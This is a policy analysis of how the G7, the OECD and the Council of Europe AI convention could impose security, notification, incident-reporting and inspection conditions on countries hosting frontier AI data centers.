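Japan launched the Hiroshima Process Friends Group in May 2024 for governments that support the spirit of the process. Brunei, Cambodia, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria and Viet Nam joined later that year. The group had 66 members at its second in-person meeting, in Tokyo in March 2026 (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2026). By August it had 70, including the EU. A parallel Partners' Community of companies and other organizations grew from 38 members to 52 between March and October.

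The G7 finished the code before the Friends group existed, so the group did not write it. A member endorses the process, attends meetings and may use ideas from the process at home. The G7 could circulate a hosting text to the group in the same way, and the terms of entry would not exclude a Nordic or Gulf host. But endorsement requires very little of a government, so it is weak evidence of whether that government would turn down an investor who refused inspections. Most of the 70 members are also unlikely to be offered a frontier site in the next few years.

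States outside the G7 can also support a single G7 text, as Australia did at Évian when it endorsed the leaders' declaration on critical minerals as a partner country. This looks more useful for hosting conditions than the Friends Group, because the G7 could approach only the countries that compete for large sites and ask each for a specific commitment. But those countries would still be signing a text that others had negotiated, and a host asked to accept inspections at its most valuable sites might reasonably want to help draft it.

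When the G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October, five guest countries, including South Korea, joined the session on protecting minors. France limited the session on AI security to the G7 and the OECD.

### Évian and the "trusted partners"

The summit of 15 to 17 June 2026 opened two days after Anthropic announced that it was closing users' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had launched on 9 June. According to B.T., the company said the US government had demanded that no foreigners have access to the two models. Officials had learned of ways around some of Fable 5's safeguards, including one meant to stop people using the model to find software flaws. Anthropic called the weakness minor.

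G7 governments responded by discussing a scheme for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. Partners would get access to advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google attended a working lunch on regulation and AI infrastructure.

In their more modest joint statement, the leaders pledged closer coordination and told finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. According to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026), they also wanted financial regulators, banks and technology companies to share information about the risks. The trusted partners scheme was still under discussion when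 the summit ended. Three months later the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, so the talks did not secure access for Britain, a G7 member.

The June restriction concerned the use of models, but it could easily affect hosts. A data center abroad employs local staff, and the US would regard a host's inspectors as foreign nationals. If the US government applied a similar order to data centers that run restricted models, an operator might break American rules by admitting inspectors under condition (d). The host would need an exemption, and a trusted partners scheme would be a sensible place to include one.

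Such a scheme could also give hosts a reason to accept condition (a). The United States wants American model weights kept safe abroad, and its allies want to use American models. A country that enforced an agreed security standard at its sites could qualify as a trusted partner and receive access in return. Hosts would find this more attractive than a declaration under which they took on costs and got nothing. But the United States could withdraw access at any time, while the host's security law would remain in force.

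### The chair's statement of 20 October

AI safety had moved up the agenda by the time the digital ministers met again in October. On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts that day about setting up an international AI safety organization (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). The October meeting produced something smaller, a statement by the French chair on the security of frontier AI models. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) describes the statement in detail in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, using the Japanese government's provisional translation.

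The statement divides the risks into two groups. Some come from the models themselves, through cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. Others come from malicious people who use models for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. The ministers discussed measures that providers could take at every stage of development, including before release, when a model exists only as weights in a data center and condition (a) matters most.

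The statement calls for members to take a coordinated and converging approach to identifying and understanding incidents and sharing information about them. Jiji Press, a Japanese news agency, reported that the ministers discussed how to ensure rapid reporting and response after cyberattacks involving advanced AI. This is the closest the G7 has come to condition (c), but it would have to cover more kinds of incident, since a reporting system built for attacks carried out with AI models could miss the theft of weights from a data center. The published accounts mention no deadline and no duty on operators.

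Jiji Press also reported an agreement to consider common methods of assessing AI risks. In their declaration of 29 May, the G7 ministers had already promised talks with members of the Network and the OECD on making risk assessment frameworks easier to compare. A shared method would help a host decide which models need the strictest protection. It would be a better basis for condition (a) than the size of a training run alone, which is a poor guide to what a thief could do with the trained model.

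The possible new body is a dedicated high-level group. It would coordinate the G7's separate tracks, particularly if a serious problem with a frontier model developed quickly and affected several sectors at once. A footnote to the statement shows why someone thought this necessary. It lists four channels that already exist:

- the Digital and Technology Working Group;
- the Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of national cybersecurity agencies;
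- the Cyber Expert Group, made up of specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities;
- the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which belongs to the foreign ministers' track under the French presidency.

A major theft of weights from a hosted data center could concern all four. The high-level group would give the host, the operator's home government and the other members one place to deal with it. But the ministers considered the group only as one of several options, and the statement does not set it up. For practical work, the statement relies on existing bodies, including the Network, the OECD and international standards organizations, and on the existing system of voluntary company reports under the code.

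The finance track has moved faster. On 15 October Japan's finance minister said that G7 finance ministers had approved tabletop exercises, in which officials rehearse their response to an imagined attack that uses frontier AI. Reuters' *G-7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyberattacks* adds that the authorities will use the results to revise their manuals, and that private financial institutions may take part. An exercise about a compromised data center would be an easy way to test condition (c) before anyone wrote it into law. It would quickly show whether governments agree on what counts as an incident and whether the host knows whom to call.

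G7 foreign ministers addressed frontier AI in their own declaration after meeting in Paris on 9 and 10 November. According to the Azerbaijani news report *G7 ölkələri süni intellekt texnologiyalarının təhlükəsizliyinin vacibliyini vurğulayıb* (Day.Az), the passage on AI covers the misuse of models by hostile states and other actors and calls for stronger safety and resilience. In the chair's statement, France described frontier models as crossing borders in their development, deployment and impact. This description reappears almost word for word outside the G7, in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

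### Political weight and missing hosts

The G7 passes the mandate test more easily than the Network does. Its leaders can agree on any of the four conditions, and they direct the ministries that would carry them out. A G7 text would not legally bind members, but a government that wanted to act on one would already have its leader's agreement.

The G7's membership is a weaker point. The group includes the United States but, like the Network, not the United Arab Emirates or India. Unlike the Network, it has Germany and Italy as full members, but it lacks Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, which are in the Network. Norway and Iceland belong to neither the G7 nor the EU, so they have no voice in the G7's work.

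Hosting conditions agreed only by the G7 could therefore send projects to the Gulf. The United States could partly address this by using its power over chips to write the same conditions into its supply agreements with Gulf states, which were not part of the G7's discussion. It would have to be willing to do so, and a company selling chips to the Gulf would have reasons to lobby against it.

The G7 has almost no means of enforcement. It has no inspectors, no complaints procedure and no schedule for checking whether members apply a given text. The G7 Research Group grades how well members keep selected commitments, but it is made up of outside academics, who could not tell whether a host's inspections took place. The G7's one severe sanction in recent decades was to exclude Russia from what was then the G8 in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, and members would not do that to an ally over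 a waived inspection.

The remaining difficulty is that, on the usual rotation, the United States takes over the presidency from France in January 2027. It would then choose the priorities and write the drafts for a year, until the United Kingdom takes over in 2028. The Trump administration would be unlikely to put condition (d) on the agenda, but it might well support condition (a) as a way to protect American technology abroad, and perhaps condition (c) too.

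An American presidency could even help with membership, because the country that holds the presidency chooses the guests. In 2020, when the United States last held it, Trump said he wanted to invite Australia, India, South Korea and Russia, although the leaders never met in person that year. Inviting the first three, or the UAE, would bring in some of the hosts that the G7 lacks. But a host that wants notice of training runs or a right of inspection would probably have to wait for the British presidency or try another forum.

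## The OECD's reporting system and its stronger legal instruments

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), based in Paris, has about forty members, mostly wealthy democracies. Unlike the G7, it has a founding treaty, a permanent staff and the power to adopt binding decisions. It runs the system through which companies report on how they apply the G7's Hiroshima code, so it already collects a little information on how developers guard their models.

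### How companies report on the Hiroshima code

G7 digital ministers promised in March 2024 to monitor the code, and the G7 asked the OECD to work out how. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and a dozen other organizations joined the task force that advised on the design. Between July and September 2024, 20 organizations in 10 countries tested a draft. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*, they wanted fewer repeated questions and clearer terms, and they worried about what would happen to confidential information in their answers. The OECD launched the finished system on 7 February 2025.

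The first questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections. As Bogen, Kerry and colleagues explain in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), any organization that develops or deploys advanced AI could answer if its home country belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or had endorsed the OECD's AI Principles. (The Global Partnership is a network of governments that joined forces with the OECD in 2024.)

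Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organizations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) designed it to attract smaller companies and to let model developers, application developers and deployers concentrate on the questions relevant to them. It replaced many of the open-ended questions with tick boxes. The OECD estimates that the form takes three to four hours to complete.

A few questions in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* concern the data center. A company can tick boxes to report that it restricts physical access to the servers holding its models, stores model weights in access-controlled environments and watches for suspicious behaviour by insiders, or that it has delegated these duties by contract to a model or infrastructure provider. The form has no questions about who that provider is or where it keeps the weights, both of which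 a host would want to know. It also has none about the host government's terms, the size of training runs or deadlines for reporting incidents. Companies do describe how they use incident reports, what information they share and with whom, and how they keep records of incidents. They may also state when an incident is serious enough to raise with outside parties.

The tick boxes make reports easier to compare but less informative on security. A company that only locks its server room and one that could keep out a foreign intelligence service might tick the same box. Each can choose to give details in its answer to an open question about its main security measures. Data center operators may file reports too, but the form doesn't list their role, so they would have to tick "other".

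### Sixty reports that nobody verifies

By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 of them in 2025 and 35 in October and November 2026. About 16 organizations filed in both years, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a preparatory school in South Korea. No French organization filed in 2025, but ten did in 2026, including RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport.

The list lacks several of the companies that matter most for hosting. Meta helped design the system but does not appear, and neither do Oracle and CoreWeave, two large suppliers of computing power to AI developers. No company from the Gulf has filed a report. More than 50 organizations pledged in May to use the new version, but fewer than half of them had a 2026 report on the list by 19 November. Amazon, one of those without a 2026 report, had last reported on 31 October 2025. The OECD accepts reports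 at any time, so some of the others may be late.

A company attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff then check that the company comes from an eligible country, that it answered every question and that its links work. They do not check whether the answers are true.

A company that reports gets its name and logo on an OECD web page. It can lose that listing if it reports late, ignores a request for more information or behaves in a way that contradicts its report. Without their own checks, OECD staff would probably learn of such a contradiction from a journalist, a regulator or a former employee. Companies face no fines, and a complete but vague report has no consequences.

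*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, September 2025) analyses the first 20 reports, and the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarizes its findings. Companies widely reported security practices such as penetration testing, in which hired hackers try to break in, and real-time monitoring. Developers of highly capable models had set thresholds at which a model's abilities would trigger extra safeguards. Several companies said preparing a report had improved coordination among their technical, legal and executive teams. They strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, which they thought would penalize honesty and discourage others from taking part.

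Bogen and colleagues were more critical after reading 24 reports, surveying 110 people and interviewing some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Most did not clearly separate what a company already did from what it planned, and they rarely included figures that would show whether a practice worked. Some leading model developers relied heavily on links to their own published documents and were vague about how their policies worked. A host would learn little from such a report about whether a developer meets condition (a), the minimum standard for protecting weights.

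Governments could still make more use of the system. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments count a good report in a company's favour when buying AI services or awarding funding. A host could go further and require a report on the specific site before granting a permit. But the OECD publishes every report in full and tells companies to leave out confidential information, so the host would need to collect details of guards, locks and network defences privately.

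### From declarations to treaties

The questionnaire is the weakest of the OECD's tools. The organization has developed more than 500 legal instruments since 1961, and any of the four kinds in this table could include hosting conditions.

| Instrument | Who agrees to it | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The governments that sign it | None | Declaration on International Investment and Multinational Enterprises, 1976 |
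| Recommendation | The OECD's members, by consensus | Not binding; governments should do their best to carry it out | AI Principles, 2019 |
| Decision | The OECD's members, by consensus | Binding on every member that did not abstain | Decision on waste shipments, 2001 |
| International agreement | The governments that ratify it | Binding on them | Anti-Bribery Convention, 1997 |

Even a declaration can have some practical effect. The 1976 declaration has guidelines attached for companies operating "in or from" the 51 countries that support it, a phrase that covers both a data center operator's home state and its host. Each of those governments runs a contact point that hears complaints against companies. The contact point can offer mediation and publish its conclusions, but it cannot order a company to do anything.

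The OECD's best-known text on AI, the AI Principles, is a recommendation. According to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the 36 members at the time adopted the principles with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. More countries have joined since, because governments can adhere to a recommendation without becoming OECD members. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes India and Saudi Arabia, welcomed principles drawn from the same text.

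Recommendations can be much more specific than the AI Principles. In one on waste management, the OECD calls on members to have legal requirements "such as authorisations/licences/permits, or standards". A recommendation on hosting data centers could use similar language. The related decision on waste shipments comes with standard forms for notifying authorities, so the OECD also has a precedent for binding notification rules.

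OECD members rarely choose binding decisions. They once had a decision on dumping radioactive waste at sea, with its own monitoring mechanism, but repealed it in 1996 after a wider treaty had banned the practice. The OECD's *Decision of the Council* records that all members consented to the repeal.

The OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* normally requires the mutual agreement of all members for decisions and recommendations. A member that abstains does not block a measure, which then applies only to the other members. This could help with condition (d), the host's right of inspection. If the United States abstained, its allies could still adopt the condition, and their inspection laws would bind American operators on their territory. But the United States could also block the condition by voting against it.

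### Peer review under the Anti-Bribery Convention

The OECD's strictest peer review comes from its Anti-Bribery Convention, whose origin resembles the case for common hosting conditions. In 1977 the United States made it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials. American companies complained that foreign competitors could still win contracts with bribes, so the US government pressed its allies to adopt the same rule. OECD members agreed a recommendation in 1994 and signed the convention in December 1997. It came into force in February 1999 and now has more than 40 parties, including several countries outside the OECD.

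The parties examine one another in a working group. For each review, experts from two lead countries study the reviewed country's law, visit the country, and question prosecutors, companies and outside critics. The whole group then adopts a report, which the reviewed country cannot veto, and the OECD publishes it. In the first round, the group assessed whether each country had passed an adequate law. In later rounds, it has assessed whether each country enforces that law, which is also what the members of a hosting agreement would most need to know.

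Britain tested this system in December 2006, when it dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by the defence company BAE Systems, citing national security. The working group sent examiners and published a severe report in October 2008, warning that other countries' companies and development banks might have to take extra care when dealing with British firms. Parliament passed a new Bribery Act in 2010. Domestic critics had been calling for one for years, so the working group was not solely responsible, but its warning meant that further delay could hurt British firms commercially.

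The convention also prohibits states from letting national economic interest influence a prosecution. A text on data center hosting could similarly bar them from waiving an inspection to win an investment.

The system's limits are just as relevant. Britain took more than three years to change its law, and a developer could finish several training runs in that time. In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the American bribery law, arguing that it put American companies at a disadvantage, and his administration resumed it in June under narrower guidelines. The United States had pressed for the convention, but the convention did not stop it from loosening its own enforcement. Trump's argument would apply equally well to hosting conditions.

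### Common terms for export credit

A government can help foreign buyers afford its country's exports by lending them money or guaranteeing their loans. Without common limits, each government can win an order by offering a cheaper or longer loan than its rivals. To stop this, governments agreed the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits in 1978. Its participants include the United States, the EU, Japan, Canada, Australia, South Korea and the UK, but not every OECD member. The OECD lists it separately from its decisions, recommendations and treaties because it is an understanding among the participants without the legal force of a treaty.

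The Arrangement sets minimum interest rates, minimum fees for risk and maximum repayment periods. Buyers must normally pay at least 15 percent of the contract price up front. A government that wants to depart from certain terms must notify the other participants, who may match its offer. Matching penalizes the first government, which still pays for a more generous loan but no longer gains an advantage from it.

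Officials drafting hosting conditions could borrow the membership model, in which the participants are the governments that compete for the business. They could also borrow the notice rule, so that a host planning to waive an inspection for a particular project would have to tell its rivals beforehand.

A separate understanding on export credits for ships, published by the OECD, has two other useful provisions. If one participant gives notice that it will withdraw, any other can leave on the same date, so nobody has to keep to the terms alone. The terms are binding only for credit with official support, but governments also promise their "best endeavours" to prevent more favourable terms elsewhere.

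Hosts could likewise tie the test package to public support, applying it to every large AI site that receives help such as a tax holiday, a subsidy, public land or a faster grid connection. Few companies would refuse all of these, particularly the grid connection. A government would be setting terms for its own support, as it does with export credit, and might not need a new law to start.

Matching, however, would work badly as a penalty in a hosting agreement. When one government offers an unusually cheap loan, its rivals can match it at some cost to their budgets. But if a host waives inspections and its rivals do the same, every site becomes less secure and the developer gets what it wanted. The agreement would need a different penalty, such as excluding the host from shared incident reports or, if the United States agreed, from favourable access to chips.

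Violations would also be harder to detect. A loan has a written interest rate and repayment period, and a buyer has an incentive to tell one government what another has offered. A skipped inspection leaves no such record, and both the host and the operator may want to hide it.

The Arrangement also does not cover China, a major export lender, and talks on wider rules that included China stalled in 2020. Existing participants want more freedom. In April 2026 the heads of the G7 countries' export credit agencies agreed to work together on a second modernization of the Arrangement to make it "fit for purpose". Their communiqué, *Heads of G7 Export Credit Agencies* (2026), favours "enhanced financing flexibilities" and raises doubts about the purpose of further transparency. Hosts that agreed common conditions without the United Arab Emirates could soon come under similar pressure to relax them.

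### The test package as a recommendation

The most demanding realistic option is a recommendation under which members agree to peer review and tell their regulators to impose the four conditions. Unlike the Hiroshima code, it would address states, so each government would accept responsibility for what happens at the sites it hosts. A binding decision would be stronger, but members seldom adopt one, and a treaty on inspecting American-run data centers looks even less likely.

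Members could agree on condition (a) in principle fairly easily, but they would struggle to name a standard. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that developers and operators treat AI sites like ordinary data centers or improvise their own controls. It suggests adapting SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. The OECD recommendation could require protection against a stated class of attacker and refer to such a standard once one exists.

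For condition (b), notice of training runs above 10^26 operations, the OECD could write a common form, as it did for waste shipments. As in a G7 text, the threshold would belong in an annex, which an OECD committee could revise. Five years after adopting the AI Principles, the OECD (2024) assessed how governments had implemented them and whether they were still relevant. A computing threshold would need much more frequent review.

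Condition (c) fits the OECD's existing work on AI incidents, with one important gap. Its 2024 definition of an AI incident requires actual harm, such as injury, property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. Events that could plausibly lead to harm are classed only as "hazards", and a quiet theft of weights would be too, unless the recommendation named it explicitly.

Inspection under condition (d) is the most likely to be dropped during drafting. The OECD is an economic organization, but it has experience with security issues that overlap with foreign investment. In 2009 it adopted guidelines under which host states' security restrictions on investment should be transparent and proportionate. American negotiators could cite that standard to limit what inspectors may see, and hosts could cite it to show that they treat foreign and domestic operators alike.

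Peer reviewers could establish how many inspections a host had carried out, how many it had waived and whether inspectors had seen the customer records, though they could not publish what inspectors found at a secure site. They could also question inspectors and operators separately, as examiners do with prosecutors and companies in bribery reviews. A host could still carry out superficial inspections, but it could not hide a complete lack of inspections without misleading the reviewers.

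The OECD meets the membership test better than the G7 or the Network. Its members include every G7 country, Australia, South Korea and the Nordic states. India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the UAE are not members, but they could adhere to a recommendation, and members could invite them to help draft it. The UAE would have little reason to accept inspections unless it received something in return. Members would have to offer that themselves, since the OECD has no chips to supply.

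Earlier cases suggest that all this would take several years. The OECD adopted the AI Principles about a year after it decided to convene an expert group, and it launched the reporting system 11 months after the G7 ministers' promise. Neither required much of governments. The bribery rules took more than three years to go from a recommendation to a signed treaty, and the first reviews of enforcement began in 2001. Even updating an existing recommendation on reviewing company mergers, which a working party began discussing in 2023, took multiple drafts and consultation with other policy groups, according to the OECD.

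If work on a hosting recommendation began in early 2027, members might adopt it in late 2028 or 2029. They would then need time to change their laws, so the first published reviews would probably appear in 2030 or 2031. Companies are already choosing sites and negotiating for power, and many of the data centers the recommendation was meant to cover would be running by then.

The OECD could revise its questionnaire sooner. The second version launched about 15 months after the first. A third could have a section for data center operators, with questions on where they hold unreleased weights, which government may inspect the site and how quickly they report a theft. Companies could decline to answer, and nobody would verify the replies. Still, hosts would have a public statement to compare with what an operator tells them privately.

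## The Council of Europe convention on AI

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 European states. It includes all 27 EU countries but is separate from the European Union, and countries outside Europe can join many of its treaties. It already has a binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (the Framework Convention), which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. An OECD recommendation on hosting, by contrast, would not be legally binding, however strict its peer review.

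Eleven states outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate the convention, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and Israel. The EU also took part, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. The text leaves each government a lot of discretion, probably because so many governments had to accept it.

### A treaty about rights

Article 1 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires parties to ensure that activities in the lifecycle of AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must "adopt or maintain" measures to do this, so a government can rely on laws it already has. According to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), it can also use administrative guidance or agreements with industry.

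The explanatory report gives model building as an example of a lifecycle activity, so training a frontier model counts as one. The examples do not include building or guarding a data center, but the drafters deliberately left the list open. They did not intend to regulate AI technology as such, and the treaty has no express rules on the economic side of AI. The Council of Europe's cooperation agreement with Microsoft, a major data center operator, is also meant to promote human rights (Council of Europe, 2026).

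A hosting condition would therefore need a link to rights, democracy or the rule of law. The link is plausible for condition (a), the minimum protection of model weights. A foreign government that stole a frontier model could use it to monitor dissidents or interfere in an election, and the developer could not switch it off. The same argument supports condition (c), on incident reports. Condition (b) is harder to justify on these grounds, because a host can infer little about whose rights a model might affect from the number of operations in its training run.

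### How far the treaty reaches companies

Under Article 3, parties must apply the treaty to AI activities by public authorities and by companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's main obligations to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. A data center that runs models for a ministry could therefore fall under the full treaty while a commercial site next door does not. For the commercial site, a government might argue that encouraging companies to follow the Hiroshima code is enough.

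The United States and its non-European allies pushed for this choice, according to The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI*. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered only federal agencies, and American negotiators wanted the treaty to do the same. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effectiveness. "Exemption" is slightly too strong, since every party must address private-sector risks, though it can do so without imposing any new rule on a company.

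Each party has to declare its choice when it signs or when it ratifies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the three declarations made so far:

- Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly to private companies.
- Ukraine will take other appropriate measures.
- The EU will apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU.

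Norway's declaration is the most useful for hosting conditions. The EU's wording fits developers and their customers, but a company that only rents out computing power does not obviously do any of the three activities it lists. The UK, Canada, Japan and the United States have not declared a choice and can wait to do so until they ratify. Parties may change their declarations at any time, so a host that had promised full coverage could reduce it while competing for a project.

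### Security, defence and unreleased models

A party does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, whether a government or a company carries them out. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption. The explanatory report describes a narrower one, under which the activities must still comply with international human rights law and the treaty still covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses. But the treaty gives no outside body the power to overrule a party's view of its own security. A government that regards frontier AI as a strategic asset could therefore claim the exemption for much of the activity at a large site.

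The treaty does not cover national defence. The drafters took this exclusion from the Council's statute, so it would also limit any later text the Council wrote. Protecting a commercial data center from thieves does not look like a defence matter, and the Council has dealt with computer crime for decades. A site that trains models for an army would be much harder to include in such a text.

The research exemption limits the treaty's coverage of the test package the most. The treaty does not apply to research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would therefore not normally cover condition (b), which requires notice before a training run starts, or the part of condition (a) that concerns unreleased weights.

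The research exemption has one gap that could help hosts. Under Article 25, parties exchange information about significant effects of AI on rights and democracy, including risks that have arisen in research. A host could use this article to warn other governments that an unreleased model has been stolen. But the host would first have to find out about the theft, and the article does not oblige the operator to report it.

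### Duties a host could build on

Article 16, on risk management, requires parties to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before a system's first use. Each party must also assess whether some uses call for a ban or moratorium. Governments can choose their own method and focus on certain categories of system, so a host country could prioritize frontier models.

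The provision closest to condition (a) is Article 12, on reliability. Under it, a party's measures could include requirements for "adequate quality and security throughout the lifecycle", but these requirements are optional. Neither article specifies which attackers a site should be able to keep out.

For condition (c), a host could build on the monitoring and documentation that Article 16 requires. It would have to add the 72-hour deadline, a definition of a serious incident and an authority to receive the reports.

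The convention offers a better starting point for condition (d), on inspections, than the Hiroshima code does. Article 26 requires each party to have an independent oversight body with the "necessary powers, expertise and resources". A host could give that body the right to enter data centers and read customer records, but the treaty does not require this, and the body's task would be to check compliance with a treaty about rights. The explanatory report mentions giving independent auditors access to "aspects of artificial intelligence systems", which suggests examining a model more than inspecting the data center that houses it.

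Two of the final clauses would affect hosting conditions applied under the treaty. A party may specify the territory that the treaty covers, but according to the explanatory report it may not exclude part of its territory without a valid reason. This should prevent a host from exempting a special zone for AI data centers. Federal states may limit their obligations to match their constitutions. In Canada and the United States, provinces and states control much of the planning and electricity regulation that a host would use to enforce its conditions. Where the central government cannot require them to legislate, it only has to inform them of the treaty's provisions and encourage them to act.

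### Reports to the Conference of the Parties

Once the treaty is in force, its parties will meet as the Conference of the Parties. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the treaty to public bodies and private companies. The Conference can recommend interpretations, discuss problems and help settle disputes.

The AI convention provides no way to fine a party or order it to change a law. The Council's European Court of Human Rights hears cases under the 1950 human rights convention and would have no jurisdiction over the AI convention. If one party accused another of ignoring its obligations, they would have to negotiate or agree on another peaceful way to settle the dispute. A party can leave after about three months' notice.

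The treaty does not provide for examiner visits like those under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention. But the Conference decides the format and process of the national reports and could use that power to introduce some form of peer review. It must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so a party that disliked close examination could object from the start.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

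The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. It had ten signatories on the first day, including the EU, the UK and the United States. Albania became the 21st on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

The EU is the only signatory to have ratified the convention, which it did on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua (*Європа вводить обов'язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*). The treaty was not yet in force in September, and on 23 October the Dutch Treaty Database showed no further signatures or ratifications.

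The EU's ratification counts toward the five required but not toward the three that must come from Council members, because the EU is not a member. The treaty therefore needs four more ratifications, including at least three from Council members. No EU country has signed in its own name, and unless one does, the three would have to come from the 15 non-EU Council members that have signed. Norway, Switzerland and the UK could supply all three.

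| Position on 23 October 2026 | Existing or possible host states |
|---|---|
| Signed but not ratified | Canada, Iceland, Israel, Japan, Norway, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States |
| Covered through the EU, with no signature of their own | Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands and the other EU countries |
| Helped to negotiate but have not signed | Australia |
| Neither negotiated nor signed | India, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates |

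Australia can still sign because it took part in the negotiations. The countries in the last row can join only once the treaty is in force and the Council invites them, and an invitation requires the unanimous consent of the parties. Any single party could therefore block the UAE, whose human rights record would make an invitation controversial.

Other AI texts also have a largely Western membership. ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* (2024) cites a UN report that found only seven states had adopted all the AI governance documents it examined, while 118 had adopted none, and warns that the new treaty may have the same problem. The signatories look more promising as a group of hosts. They include the United States, as well as Canada and, through the EU, Finland, which are two of the four countries that rank above the United States in the Carnegie cost model when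 an American site is delayed by a year. However, the United States signed under President Biden and is unlikely to ratify under an administration that opposes global AI rules.

### "Expressive hard law"

Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer and analyst at Meridiam Infrastructure North America, calls the treaty "expressive hard law". According to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, he argues that the treaty is hard law in form because governments negotiated binding obligations. In practice it mostly expresses support for a principle, because its institutions have not started work. A government that signs gains some reputation as a supporter of human rights in AI without having to make immediate, detailed changes to its own law.

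Slow domestic procedures may explain part of the delay. But governments may also be wary of the Conference, which could gradually develop common expectations and narrow their freedom to regulate AI. They have more reason to hesitate if their competitors have not accepted similar obligations, and a country trying to attract data centers might prefer to wait for its rivals. The EU could move first because it already had the AI Act. A country with no comparable law would have more work to do before ratifying.

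A signature already has legal effect, which is the reply to Jimoh. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose while ratification is pending. Portfolio therefore describes signature as less than a full legal commitment but more than a political gesture.

This is legally correct, but the duty requires very little. A signatory can end it by making clear that it will not ratify, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The duty would also hardly affect hosting. The convention requires neither inspections nor a particular security standard, so a signatory would not defeat its purpose by waiving an inspection or letting a data center operate with poor security. For hosts, Jimoh's description is accurate for now, although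 four more ratifications would set up the institutions he says are missing.

### Three ways to add the package

If the four missing ratifications arrived in January 2027, the treaty would enter into force on 1 May 2027. The Conference would then have a year to adopt its rules, and the first parties would have to submit their reports by May 2029. Hosts could try to add the package to the treaty through interpretation, an amendment or a protocol.

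The Conference could recommend that parties interpret "security" in Article 12 to include protecting model weights, and that their monitoring under Article 16 include prompt incident reports. Parties would have to consider such a recommendation in good faith but would not have to follow it. This could produce a non-binding version of condition (a) and part of condition (c) for models already in use, whose weights are often still secret and worth stealing. It could not extend to unreleased models, because the Conference cannot remove an explicit exemption through interpretation. The treaty also has no wording that could plausibly support a duty to give notice of a training run or a right to enter a data center.

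Parties could amend the treaty itself, including its research exemption. Any party can propose an amendment, but the Council's Committee of Ministers must approve it and every party must then accept it. The drafters intended this procedure mainly for minor procedural and technical changes. A single party could block the hosting conditions or take years to accept them. The EU took 20 months to ratify the treaty after signing it. Amendment would be easiest just after the treaty entered into force, when it might have only five parties, but the conditions would then bind very few hosts. Each country that joined later could also block an amendment.

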